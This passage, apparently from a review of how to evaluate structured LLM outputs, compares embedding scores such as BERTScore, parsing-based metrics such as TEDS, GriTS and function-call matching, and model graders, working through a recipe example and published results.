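Finally, the scores are repeatable as long as the encoder stays the same. Anyone reporting an embedding score therefore has to name the encoder and how it produced the vectors. When Aynetdinov and Akbik switched to a different encoder, the Kendall correlation with human ratings fell from 0.879 to 0.870 or 0.756, depending on how they extracted the vector. (Kendall correlation measures how often two rankings agree about which of two items is better, on a scale from −1 to 1.)

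### How well the scores match human ratings

Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on 149 translation systems in 14 language directions. For single sentences, its F1 agreed with human ratings better than BLEU did in all 14. From German into English, for example, the Kendall correlation was 0.550 for BERTScore and 0.415 for BLEU. BERTScore had less room to improve on BLEU when comparing whole systems, because BLEU's Pearson correlation was already above 0.94 in 12 of the directions.

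"BERTScore: Evaluating Text Generation with BERT" also tested 12 systems that write captions for images. BLEU had almost no correlation with human judgments (−0.02). BERTScore's recall had a correlation of 0.89, but its F1 had only 0.32 and its precision −0.11, so an evaluator who used either of those would have learned very little about how people judged the systems.

Aynetdinov and Akbik compared 12 language models on 252 instructions. Their whole-text embedding score came closest to the human raters' ranking of the models, with a Kendall correlation of 0.879, compared with 0.855 for a GPT-4 grader, 0.848 for BERTScore and 0.667 for BLEU. They left out GPT-4's own answers when testing the GPT-4 grader. These correlations rest on only 12 average scores, and the models ranged from GPT-4 to models with no training in following instructions. One person did most of the new rating. The result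 supports using embeddings to rank very different models, but it is weak evidence about how well embeddings score single answers.

A more recent test is closer to structured output. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* compares scores for short repair instructions written in a fixed form, such as "replace tire". Its human raters judged how well each instruction matched the repair on record:

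| Score | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-text cosine | 0.733 | 0.607 |
| Model grader | 0.724 | 0.678 |
| BLEURT (trained on human ratings) | 0.703 | 0.566 |
| Shared words, weighted by rarity | 0.683 | 0.564 |
| BERTScore | 0.676 | 0.537 |
| Edit distance | 0.655 | 0.526 |
| BLEU | 0.579 | 0.467 |

Only the model grader beat the whole-text cosine on Kendall correlation. BERTScore was barely ahead of edit distance and slightly behind a weighted count of shared words, which needs no encoder. Contextual embeddings therefore helped in this test, but matching them token by token did not help much.

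### Numbers

Output B shows why a single wrong number has so little effect on BERTScore. Suppose its eleven correct tokens each have a similarity of 1 and that "120" and "220" have a similarity of 0.9. BERTScore would then be 11.9/12, or 0.99. Even if the oven temperature had six times the weight of any other token, the score would be 16.4/17, or 0.96.

Measurements on real encoders show the same problem. In *FinNuE*, Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that sentences reporting a 2% and a 20% increase in revenue had a BERTScore of 0.97. In another example, "4%" scored as more similar to "40%" than to "3.56%". They explain that the tokeniser splits 3.56 into "3", "." and "56", so no token represents the whole value. Greedy matching then pairs "4" with "40", which have similar vectors.

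BERTScore is somewhat sensitive to the size of a number. Huang and colleagues made several versions of each sentence with randomly changed numbers, and BERTScore ranked the closest version above the furthest one 92% of the time. When they compared changes in two different sentences, it gave the smaller change the higher score only 67% of the time, so a single pass mark for many different outputs may be unreliable.

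In a variant with rule-based changes, the accuracy across sentences fell to 48%, about the same as guessing. That figure is probably too low, because Huang and colleagues measure the distance between numbers without their units. They therefore count "110 million" and "0.11 billion" as far apart, and would penalize a score that correctly treated them as equal.

Whole-text vectors also have trouble with numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) paired questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with two answers that differed only in the number, such as 20% and 5%. Across 13 encoders, the correct answer was closer to the question only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Encoders built from large language models averaged 56%, and older designs averaged 51%. This task is harder than comparing an output with a reference, because the encoder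 also has to represent what "over 15%" means.

Zhang and colleagues documented this problem in the original BERTScore paper, which ranked 560 translations by similarity to the reference, both by BERTScore and by human judgment, with 1 as the most similar. One translation had "English" where the reference had "German", and it ranked 131st by BERTScore but 558th by human judgment. Another gave a man's height as 1.80 metres instead of 5ft 11in, and it ranked 551st by BERTScore but 124th by human judgment. BERTScore placed the translation with the factual error above the one with an equivalent height, which is the same mistake as scoring output B above output A.

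### Negation and order

A sentence and its negation often get similar vectors because they share most of their words. This isn't a problem as long as correct answers are even closer to the reference. In an example from *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025), the reference was very similar to its own negation, but even more similar to the model's answer.

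*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example where the ranking does fail. Two long sentences about research grants were identical except that one had "may be available" and the other "may very well be available". Their whole-text similarity was 0.96, but negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

Output C contains exactly the same words as the reference in a different order, so each token has an identical match. If the vectors didn't depend on context, C would get a perfect BERTScore. Its score can be lower only because each token's vector changes with the words around it.

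Context helps to some extent. Zhang and colleagues tested pairs such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York", mixed with true paraphrases. For each metric, they measured the chance that a true paraphrase would score higher than a false one. The chance was 0.53 for BLEU, barely better than guessing, and 0.69 for BERTScore. BERTScore is a real improvement, but it would still miss many protocols with steps in the wrong order.

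### The Greek examinations

In *Pass or Fail?*, Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis (2026) tested four models on questions from Greek school and university entrance exams. They scored the open-ended answers with BERTScore and with a model grader, Gemma-3-27B, which followed marking instructions for each subject. Because these answers were unstructured, the study is only indirect evidence about structured outputs such as tables or protocols.

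The models' average BERTScores ran from 64% to 71% across the two sets of examinations, while the grader's averages ran from 31% to 84%. These were the results for the university entrance examinations:

| Model | BERTScore | Model grader |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 63.86% | 75.49% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 66.88% | 74.01% |
| KriKri-8B | 64.77% | 59.33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.68% | 30.81% |

The two columns don't share a scale, since a BERTScore of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the answers were correct. The difference in ranking is more worrying. The grader ranked Qwen first and Llama last, while BERTScore ranked Qwen last and Llama second. On the school entrance examinations, however, both methods ranked the four models in the same order. Scores in a narrow range can still rank models sensibly, but small differences in wording can easily change the ranking.

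Kyriazi and colleagues don't report how well either method agreed with human markers, so the grader's scores don't prove the models' quality. They found that the grader was sometimes lenient, giving incorrect answers a quarter of the marks. But they also describe a completely wrong mathematics answer that got a BERTScore of 0.70 and a 0 from the grader, and it doesn't take fine judgment to see which score is more accurate.

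### Possible remedies

Rescaling would spread out the Greek scores. With a hypothetical baseline of 0.60, the gap between Gemma and Qwen on the university examinations would grow from 3 points to about 7.5. Qwen would still be last, because rescaling never changes the order.

Another option is an encoder trained on text from the relevant field, as in SciBERTScore for science and CodeBERTScore for programs. This training may help with technical vocabulary but doesn't necessarily help with numbers. Huang and colleagues tested FinBERT, an encoder further trained on 1.8 million financial documents. It ranked the closest number above the furthest 91.9% of the time, compared with 92.1% for ordinary BERT.

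Training aimed at a specific weakness seems more promising. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes encoders with extra training on negated sentences, including two based on the encoder that SemScore uses. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) proposes an add-on for existing encoders for the same purpose. Neither approach is designed to detect wrong numbers, such as an incorrect oven temperature.

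Learned metrics use a model trained to predict human ratings. BLEURT does this for general text and COMET for translation. In principle, such a model could learn that a small change in wording sometimes ruins an answer. But training it requires many human ratings, and Zhang and colleagues warned that learned metrics may work poorly outside the field they were trained on. BLEURT did well on the repair instructions, but in Aynetdinov and Akbik's test its Kendall correlation was only 0.485, and it ranked the original GPT-3 first out of 12 models when people had ranked it 11th.

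Researchers also combine scores. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025), a study of correcting errors in medical notes, averages BERTScore, BLEURT and a count of shared words. Averaging can even out the quirks of each score, but it won't reveal a wrong dose if the error doesn't lower any of the three.

Huang and colleagues suggest combining embeddings with a direct comparison of the numbers. This could catch the oven temperature in output B, but the program would first have to find each number and identify what it refers to, which is a form of parsing.

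## The case for parsing first and comparing the parts

People who favour parsing want to identify every part of an output, not just the numbers, before scoring it, because they argue that the structure carries much of the meaning. Deng and colleagues, for example, define a table as a list of rows, a list of columns and a function that assigns an entry to each pair of row and column. Under this definition, a value in the wrong column is a wrong entry, even if the text contains all the right words.

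Evaluators often discard this structure. Deng and colleagues reviewed research on turning text into tables, charts and graphs (networks of linked items, such as mind maps). For tables and graphs, most earlier studies extracted the words and compared them using a word-overlap measure or BERTScore. For charts, they usually compared the code that draws the chart. Horn and Keuper object that flattening a table into a string of tokens makes its score depend on the order in which its cells are written. Flattening also hides whether a low score comes from the layout or the contents.

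### From raw text to matched parts

The procedure has six steps:

1. Extract the answer from any surrounding text, such as "Here is your recipe".
2. Parse the answer, so that `bake(220 C, 25 min)` becomes a step called "bake" with a temperature and a time.
3. Normalise the parts, for example by converting every time to minutes.
4. Align each part of the output with its counterpart in the reference.
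5. Compare each pair in a way that suits it, such as numbers by value and names by edit distance.
6. Combine the results into a score.

Extraction is harder when a document contains several tables. Horn and Keuper show a language model the reference tables and the full output, and ask it to copy the passage that corresponds to each table. Models sometimes change the spacing when they copy, so a program uses Levenshtein distance to find the closest passage in the original output and scores that passage instead of the copy. This prevents the model from inventing a match. *PubTables-v2* (2025), a dataset for extracting tables from whole pages, pairs predicted tables with reference tables in whichever way gives the highest total score.

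The recipe needs only two rules. One converts hours to minutes, and the other identifies the arguments of `mix` by kind, so a weight is always the quantity, wherever it appears.

| Part | Reference | A (right) | B (wrong) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mix: ingredient | flour | flour | flour | flour |
| mix: quantity | 250 g | 250 g | 250 g | 250 g |
| rest: time | 30 min | 30 min | 30 min | 30 min |
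| bake: temperature | 220 C | 220 C | 120 C | 220 C |
| bake: time | 25 min | 25 min | 25 min | 25 min |
| Order of steps | mix, rest, bake | mix, rest, bake | mix, rest, bake | mix, bake, rest |

A now matches the reference completely, while B and C each have one mismatch. This corrects the ranking without a second reference or stricter instructions to the model.

### Precision, recall and F1

The usual way to combine the results is to count matching fields. Precision, recall and F1 work as they do in BERTScore, but with counts in place of similarities:

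```
precision = matching fields / fields in the output
recall    = matching fields / fields in the reference
F1        = 2 × matching fields / (fields in output + fields in reference)
```

The reference recipe's five fields are the first five rows of the table above. The last two outputs below are new. One omits the baking, and the other adds `cool(10 min)` at the end.

| Output | Precision | Recall | F1 |
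|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 5/5 | 5/5 | 1 |
| B (wrong) | 4/5 | 4/5 | 0.80 |
| C (wrong) | 5/5 | 5/5 | 1 |
| No baking | 3/3 | 3/5 | 0.75 |
| Extra cooling | 5/6 | 5/5 | 0.91 |

C gets a perfect score because the program aligned the fields by step name and ignored the order. If it aligned them by position as well, only the two `mix` fields would match, and C would score 0.40. But then a single extra step at the start would shift all the others and reduce an otherwise perfect recipe's score to zero. It is better to align by name and check the order separately, for example with edit distance over the step names.

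The final score can still hide a critical error. One wrong oven temperature among a hundred fields gives an F1 of 0.99. Evaluators can weight fields by the harm an error would do, or give no credit unless every field matches. Even if they do neither, the comparison gives them a list of mismatches that includes the temperature.

Deng and colleagues have a model grader mark each output from 0 to 100 for precision and again for recall, then combine the two marks. The score has the same form as field-level F1, but it doesn't come from a count of matching fields.

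### TEDS: comparing tables as trees

Tables need a measure that also takes account of layout. Zhong, ShafieiBavani and Jimeno Yepes (2019), in *Image-based table recognition*, introduced tree-edit-distance-based similarity, or TEDS, to score programs that convert pictures of tables into HTML, the markup language of web pages. HTML already arranges a table as a tree. This one contains two steps of the recipe:

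```
table
    thead
        tr
            td  "Step"
            td  "Setting"
    tbody
        tr
            td  "rest"
            td  "30 min"
        tr
            td  "bake"
            td  "220 C"
```

Each line is a node, so this tree has 12. The `thead` node holds the header and `tbody` the rest, while `tr` marks a row and `td` a cell. Tree edit distance is the lowest total cost of turning one tree into another. Inserting or deleting a node costs 1, and so does changing its type or the number of rows or columns that a cell spans. If two cells differ only in their text, the cost is the normalised Levenshtein distance between the texts, which is at most 1. TEDS is then:

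```
TEDS = 1 − (tree edit distance) / (number of nodes in the larger tree)
```

These are the scores for five altered versions of the table, dividing each text distance by the length of the longer text:

| Change | Distance | TEDS |
|---|---|---|
| "120 C" instead of "220 C" | 0.2 | 0.98 |
| "0.5 h" instead of "30 min" | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Header cells marked `th` instead of `td` | 2 | 0.83 |
| Header row placed in `tbody`, with no `thead` | 3 | 0.75 |
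| Baking row missing | 3 | 0.75 |

Putting the header row in the body adds 3 to the edit distance because the program has to delete `thead` and `tbody` and then insert a new `tbody` around all three rows. Many readers wouldn't notice the difference on the page, yet it adds as much as losing the baking step and fifteen times as much as the wrong oven temperature. The text comparison inside the cells also repeats the earlier mistake of penalising "0.5 h" more than "120 C".

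TEDS was still an improvement on its predecessor, which listed every pair of neighbouring cells and computed F1 over the pairs. Zhong and colleagues deliberately damaged tables to compare the two metrics. In one example, they moved most of the header cells down into the wrong rows. The older metric still gave 80%, while TEDS fell to 35%. In another, they changed about one character in ten, and the older metric dropped to 19% while TEDS stayed at 93%. They count the second result as a success because most of the text was intact. But the changed characters included digits in measurements, so someone who needed the numbers might prefer the older metric's lower score.

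Evaluators often report a second version of TEDS that ignores the text in the cells. *Hierarchical Modeling Approach to Fast and Accurate Table Recognition* (2025) uses both versions. A model that scores well on layout alone but badly on full TEDS is probably misreading characters.

### GriTS: comparing tables as grids

Smock, Pesala and Abraham (2022), in *GriTS*, avoid the tree altogether and compare tables as two-dimensional grids. If a cell spans three columns, its text appears in all three grid positions. The program selects rows and columns from each table, keeping them in their original order, so that the selected cells match as closely as possible. The score is:

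```
GriTS = 2 × (sum of the similarities of the matched cells)
        / (cells in the output + cells in the reference)
```

This is F1 with partial credit. Dividing the same sum by the number of cells in the reference gives recall, and dividing it by the number in the output gives precision. Smock and colleagues define separate versions for cell text, grid layout and cell position on the page.

The text version measures similarity by the longest common subsequence, the longest series of characters that occurs in the same order in both texts, with or without gaps. "220 C" and "120 C" share "20 C", four of their five characters, so their similarity is 0.8.

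Finding the best rows and columns together would take too long for large tables, so the program chooses them separately. This gives lower and upper limits on the true score. With the weakest model Smock and colleagues tested, the two limits differed by 0.0005 on average, so the shortcut has little effect on the score's accuracy.

In the small recipe table, header markup has no effect on GriTS. A missing baking row gives a precision of 4/4, a recall of 4/6 and a GriTS score of 0.80. GriTS also treats rows and columns equally. When Smock and colleagues removed half the rows or half the columns from 44,381 tables, the GriTS score was nearly the same either way. The TEDS score was not, because its tree has a node for each row but none for each column. In a ten-by-ten table, losing five rows removes 55 nodes, while losing five columns removes 50.

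The comparison inside the cells is still a weakness. "120 C" reduces the score to 0.97 and "0.5 h" reduces it to 0.89, so the wrong value again scores higher than the equivalent one. This may help explain why GriTS agreed with Horn and Keuper's human raters only slightly better than TEDS did. The weakness is fairly easy to fix because the formula works with any similarity measure that ranges from 0 to 1. If the evaluator converts units and then requires equal numbers, "0.5 h" scores 1 and "120 C" scores 0.83.

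### Matching function calls

A function call names a function and gives it arguments, as in `bake(220 C, 25 min)`. AI agents use such calls to search databases, send messages or place orders. *Gorilla* (2023), a study of language models that write calls to machine-learning libraries, explains that running a call may not be enough to check it, because the call can run successfully but load the wrong model. More than 40 models in the study's collection could classify an image.

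*Gorilla* parses each call into an abstract syntax tree, with the function and its arguments as nodes, and looks for the same nodes in a database of known calls. It checks the arguments that identify the model, such as `densenet121`, and ignores optional ones, such as `pretrained=True`.

In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to thousands of functions in several programming languages. *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) summarises the matching rules. The function name and parameters must match, values must have the right type, and lists must be in the right order. If a request needs several calls, one wrong call makes the whole answer fail.

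These rules worked well on BFCL's own questions but badly elsewhere. Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026), in *Switchcraft*, applied them to 155,611 outputs from GPT-5.3-chat, taken from five datasets, and only 35.08% passed. They studied the rejected calls and found five recurring problems:

| Problem | A correct output that failed | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Order within a list | Two search keywords in reverse order | Ignore the order |
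| Default values | `page` left out, although its default is the expected 0 | Read defaults from the function's description |
| Spelling and format | "15 June" instead of "15th June" | Normalise the text, then compare embeddings if needed |
| Nested records | Login details identical to the reference | Compare each nested field |
| Lists of lists | A grid of numbers identical to the reference | Check which type of list the function expects |

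After the repairs, 85.84% of the same outputs passed. The pass rate rose only from 84.13% to 86.73% on BFCL's single-turn questions, but from 17.35% to 82.32% on the xLAM-60K dataset. So the checker caused most of the apparent failures outside BFCL.

Agarwal and colleagues ignore order only in some cases. Three separate sales-tax calculations can run in any order, but a command that opens a folder has to come before one that reads a file in it. For a dataset with many order-dependent sequences, they compare the first call with the first, the second with the second, and so on.

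### Named causes and repairable rules

The strongest argument for parsing is that it can identify the cause of every lost point. *PluginEval* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 3,000 requests in Chinese, only some of which need a tool. It aligns the calls by tool name before comparing the arguments, then classifies each failure as a missed call, a call the model shouldn't have made, or a wrong argument. It divides wrong arguments into mistakes about time, missing values and incorrect values. Two models with the same accuracy may fail in different ways, and a developer needs to know which failures to work on.

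Agarwal and colleagues' results show that people can also find and repair a faulty rule. Once someone corrects the rule about default values, it works for every later output, and anyone can rescore the old ones.

Looking closely at mismatches can also expose wrong reference answers. After noticing errors in early results on ConFETTI, a set of 506 conversational requests, Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5 flag suspicious reference answers for a person to review. They corrected 71 of them. In one, the user had asked for the balance of a savings account, but the reference call contained the checking account number.

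Rule-based matching is also repeatable. *Notation Matters* (2026), which compares ways of writing data for AI agents, describes BFCL as the most reproducible of its four benchmarks because its matcher avoids the cost and variation of a model grader.

Agarwal and colleagues considered BLEU and a model grader before settling on parsing. They rejected BLEU because it could score wrong calls highly and correct ones badly. They rejected the grader because it was expensive, inconsistent and often accepted calls with slightly wrong values. They give reasons but no error rates for these decisions, so their account is weaker evidence than their before-and-after test of the rules.

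### Where the rules fail

Someone has to write the comparison rules, and a new format usually needs new ones. BFCL's checker had no entry for "object", a standard JSON type, so whenever a function expected an object, the checker stopped with an error and marked the answer wrong. Edit distance and BLEU would have given those answers a perfect score because they were identical to the reference.

Rules that are too loose can also cause problems, by missing errors. When two multi-word texts still differ after normalising, Agarwal and colleagues accept them as a match if their embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.85. This helps with paraphrases, but it could let through a changed number, since embeddings of different numbers are often very similar. Horn and Keuper describe a similar risk with SCORE, a table measure that allows small shifts in a cell's position and may therefore overlook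 real errors.

Rule-based metrics such as TEDS can penalise equivalent markup. Zhong and colleagues reduced the problem in their dataset by changing all header cells to `td` and deleting attributes that affected only appearance. Other differences are harder to remove. Markdown, a simpler notation than HTML, has no merged cells, so a model writing in Markdown may have to repeat a heading above each column. Reference tables also follow their own conventions. Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, points out that one set of financial tables puts currency symbols in separate columns. A model that keeps "$" and the amount together can lose points even if its table is easy to read.

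Function-call matching has a related problem when there are several ways to complete a task. For longer tasks, BFCL runs the calls in a simulated environment and checks the final state. Agarwal and colleagues found that, depending on the model, between 12% and 45% of correct turns on these tasks included at least one failed call that the model recovered from. Comparing the calls one by one with the reference would have missed these successes.

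Finally, an output that doesn't parse may get no credit, as with invalid JSON in Singh and colleagues' benchmark. *Notation Matters* parses the model's entire response strictly as the structured document, so an introductory sentence can make it fail. Giving no credit is reasonable if the next program would also reject the answer, but the score then provides little information about whether the model had the right values. *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* (2025) prompts a language model to repair broken JSON before scoring it. This can recover correct answers, but the evaluator has to trust the repairing model not to change the values while fixing the syntax.

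Many evaluators also use a model to compare the parts. In *PluginEval*, Xu and colleagues considered exact matching inadequate for arguments, so they aligned the calls and then asked GPT-5.2 whether the arguments in each pair meant the same thing. The grader could accept aliases and reformatted numbers, but it had to treat a range of dates as different from a single date. With this method, the evaluator can still see which call went wrong, but relies on a model to decide whether an argument is wrong.

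## The case for letting a model grade

Supporters of model grading would skip the parsing and show a language model the whole output, usually with the reference. When the grader is given the reference, the method is still reference-based, like BLEU or TEDS. The disagreement is over whether a formula, a set of rules or a language model should make the comparison.

### A grading prompt

A grading prompt resembles the written instructions that a human examiner would get. In *LLM-based NLG Evaluation*, a survey of about 100 studies, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) identify its usual parts. They are a role for the grader, instructions, the text to grade with any supporting material, the criteria, and the kind of verdict to return. A prompt for the recipe could leave out the role and look like this:

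```
The task was to write a recipe as a list of steps, in the order
a cook should follow them.

Reference:
mix(flour, 250 g); rest(30 min); bake(220 C, 25 min)

Output to grade:
{output}

A model grading a recipe should judge whether a cook who followed the output would do the same things as a cook who followed the reference. It should accept different units if the amounts are equal, and accept the details inside a step in any order. It should fail the output if a step is missing, extra or out of order, or if any ingredient, quantity, time or temperature is different.

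List every difference and say whether it matters. Then write PASS or
FAIL on the last line.
```

A program inserts one output at a time, sends the prompt to the grader and reads the last line of the reply.

For output A, a competent grader should treat 0.5 hours as equal to 30 minutes, accept that the flour and its quantity have only changed places, and return PASS. For B, it should find the 120 where the reference has 220 and return FAIL, even though everything else matches. In C, every step has an identical counterpart in the reference, so the grader also has to compare the order of the steps to find the error.

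The criteria serve the same purpose as a parser's rules, but each one covers more cases. For example, the criterion "Accept different units" covers "0.5 h", "half an hour" and "1,800 seconds" without anyone having to write a separate conversion for each.

Vague criteria leave more to the grader's judgment. A template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses a score from 1 to 10 for "helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity". That may suit a chatbot's advice, but it doesn't specify how many points output B should lose for one wrong temperature.

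### From verdicts to a score

The simplest score is the share of outputs that pass. If the grader judged all three recipes correctly, the score would be 1/3.

Other graders use a scale. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) describes one that gives 0 for no agreement with the reference, 2 for partial agreement and 4 for exact agreement. The grader compares the two texts twice, in opposite orders, because the order can affect its verdict. The final score is the average of the two grades divided by 4, so grades of 4 and 2 give a score of 0.75.

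Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who have taught AI evaluation to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, advise against rating scales in *AI Evals*, their list of common questions. They argue that people disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, and often choose the middle of the scale to avoid a hard decision. To measure partial success, they prefer several pass/fail checks, such as whether each of five expected facts is present. An evaluator who wants a single number can report the share of outputs that passed every check. Output B would fail under this rule.

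### G-Eval and MT-Bench

Research on prompting language models to grade text grew quickly in 2023. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a description of the task and a criterion, such as coherence, and had it write its own evaluation steps. GPT-4 then read a news article and a summary of it, and entered a score from 1 to 5 on a form.

They noticed that models usually gave whole numbers and often the same one, so many summaries tied. To separate them, they weighted each possible score sᵢ by the probability p(sᵢ) that the model would give it:

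```
score = p(s₁) × s₁ + p(s₂) × s₂ + ... + p(sₙ) × sₙ
```

If a model gives a 3 with probability 0.2, a 4 with probability 0.5 and a 5 with probability 0.3, the score is the weighted average, 4.1. Liu and colleagues couldn't get GPT-4's probabilities at the time, so they sampled 20 answers and used the frequency of each score instead.

On a standard set of news summaries with human ratings, G-Eval's scores had an average Spearman correlation of 0.514 with the ratings, compared with 0.225 for BERTScore and 0.165 for a version of ROUGE. Its lead over the best existing method was much smaller, since UniEval, an earlier metric that uses a trained model, reached 0.474. Removing the weighting lowered G-Eval's correlation only to 0.502, and removing the generated steps lowered it only to 0.500. G-Eval also read the original article, while BERTScore and ROUGE only compared the summary with a reference,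 which may explain part of its lead over them.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested model graders on conversations. MT-Bench has 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and chose the better one. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, while two human raters agreed 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures for the first question in each conversation were 66% and 63%.

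Neither study tested tables or protocols, but they made it plausible that a prompted model could stand in for a human rater. Zheng and colleagues also described the main choices that evaluators still face, such as whether to supply a reference and whether to grade one output or compare two.

### With or without a reference

In reference-free grading, the model has to judge the output from the task, any source material and its own knowledge. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 could fail at this even on easy problems. They gave it pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders, and it accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of the 20 cases. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems when asked separately, but the wrong answers misled it. Telling it to solve the problem first reduced the failures to 6. Having it solve the problem in a separate session, then supplying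 that solution as the reference, reduced them to 3.

The prompt also needs to explain what the reference is for. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 fairly small graders on five datasets in which people had chosen the better of two answers. GPT-4o wrote most of the references.

| Prompt | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Basic, no reference | 72.3% |
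| Improved, no reference | 73.7% |
| Reference with little guidance | 74.0% |
| Reference with detailed guidance | 79.1% |

The detailed prompt included instructions for the grader to check facts, especially numbers, against the reference and to mark down unnecessary additions. Adding the reference without these instructions helped much less.

A reference can also make grading worse. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested how well a model finds errors in news summaries. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty sentences flagged and the share of correct sentences left unflagged, so guessing gives 0.5. With the original article, the grader scored 0.769. Adding a good human-written summary as a reference lowered its score to 0.618, because it flagged 70% of the correct sentences instead of 31%. The researchers think the grader treated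 true statements as errors when the reference summary didn't mention them.

On questions with one correct answer, the reference answer helped a great deal. Balanced accuracy was 0.645 with only the question and answer, 0.852 when the relevant background text was added, and 0.919 when the reference answer was added instead. Some of that advantage is mechanical, since a correct answer repeats the reference. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a reference helps if it is the only acceptable answer and does harm if it is one of many.

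Structured outputs can have one correct answer or several. An invoice has one correct total, so the grader should compare the output with the reference. A laboratory procedure may have several good versions, in which case the prompt should label the reference as an example and include the source material that any correct version must agree with.

Giving the grader the source document can matter more than which model does the grading. Kumar and colleagues asked three models, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, whether a document supported each of 1,100 claims. The models' balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

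In one case from a related dataset, an assistant retrieved three passages about building costs and replied that they didn't give the cost of adding a second floor. A grader given only this reply found no problems with it in three attempts. When also given the passages, it identified a price range per square foot in one of them.

*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that graders often departed from the reference they were given when it conflicted with what they had learned in training. This could help when the reference is out of date, as in Epstein's question on rheumatic fever, but it is a problem when the reference is right.

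### Grading one output or comparing two

A grader can score each output separately (pointwise grading) or choose the better of two (pairwise grading). Chrome for Developers' *Your mental model for AI testing* illustrates the difference with two mottos for a friendly café. "Come get coffee" and "Your morning smile in a cup" would both pass a simple check, but a grader that sees them together can choose the second for its tone.

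Comparing two responses side by side can reveal differences that are missed when each is scored separately. *PersEvalBench* (2026) contains 403 pairs of chatbot responses in which one response uses the user's history appropriately and the other doesn't. When five graders scored each response from 1 to 5, they gave the better one a higher score in 63.0% of pairs and gave both the same score in 35.9%. When they saw both responses together, they chose the better one 89.0% of the time.

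The drawback of a forced choice is that it always produces a winner, even if the difference is trivial. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that two small OpenAI models gave competing responses almost the same scores, with average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. The same models still picked winners when they compared the responses directly, and their choices often changed when they repeated the comparison. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that adding irrelevant features that graders favor reversed about 35% of pairwise choices but only 9% of single scores.

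Pairwise grading also needs many more comparisons as the number of models grows. Comparing every pair of the 28 models Epstein tested would take 378 comparisons per question.

When outputs have a correct answer, a more basic objection to pairwise grading is that it doesn't show whether either output is correct. The recipes in outputs B and C are both wrong, but a grader comparing them would have to choose one. Pairwise grading is useful for choosing between two systems, but not for checking a recipe that someone is about to follow.

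### Why evaluators use model graders

Defenders of model grading first argue that a model can grade output in any format. It can compare a Markdown table with an HTML one, or read a JSON record with a missing bracket. If the format itself matters, the evaluator can say so in the prompt or test it separately.

A capable grader model can recognize many equivalences that a programmer would otherwise have to list, such as "American" and "United States" in a nationality field. It may still need instructions for borderline cases, such as an answer more specific than the reference.

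Model grading can serve many tasks. The survey by Gao and colleagues includes graders for translation, summaries, dialogue, stories and text written from data. An evaluator who moves from recipes to invoices has to rewrite the criteria, but doesn't need a new parser or matching algorithm.

Finally, a model grader can explain its verdict, which Gao and colleagues treat as a key difference from earlier automatic scores. A cook can't learn what is wrong with output B from a BLEU score of 0.73, but could learn from a good explanation that the oven temperature is wrong. In Zheng and colleagues' study, people who had disagreed with GPT-4 read its judgments, considered them reasonable in 75% of cases, and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. This suggests that the explanations are useful to reviewers, though a wrong verdict can also come with a persuasive explanation.

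Husain and Shankar argue more practically in *Are similarity metrics (BERTScore, ROUGE, etc.) useful for evaluating LLM outputs?* (2025) that generic similarity scores are no use for most AI applications because they don't measure the failures that matter to users. Their example is an assistant for estate agents that might suggest a viewing for a property that isn't available, or confuse one type of client with another. Neither mistake necessarily makes the text less similar to a good answer. They recommend reading real outputs, identifying the failures and writing a test for each.

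They base this advice on experience and report no measurements to support it. They also accept that embedding similarity is useful in search and for measuring how varied a set of outputs is.

They don't recommend a model grader for every failure, either. A program can look up whether a property is available, so they would use code for that failure and a model grader for the confusion between clients. *AI Evals* also recommends code for checking whether JSON is valid or whether a function call has the right arguments. A model grader takes more work to set up, because they want an expert to label 100 to 200 examples for each type of failure to test it. The same method therefore works for many tasks, but the evaluator has to check it again for each new one.

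### One rubric or many checks

A rubric is a set of criteria for judging an answer, often with a description of what earns each score. An evaluator can put the whole rubric in one prompt or divide it into separate checks. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of using one:

- **Single rubric:** the grader gets the full rubric and returns one score.
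- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric to make it more detailed and structured.
- **List of items:** the grader checks each required item in a separate call, and a program adds up the results.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a model divides a general rubric into smaller criteria, and a program chooses their weights.
- **DSPy:** software of that name tries different versions of the prompt and keeps the one that works best on artificial examples.

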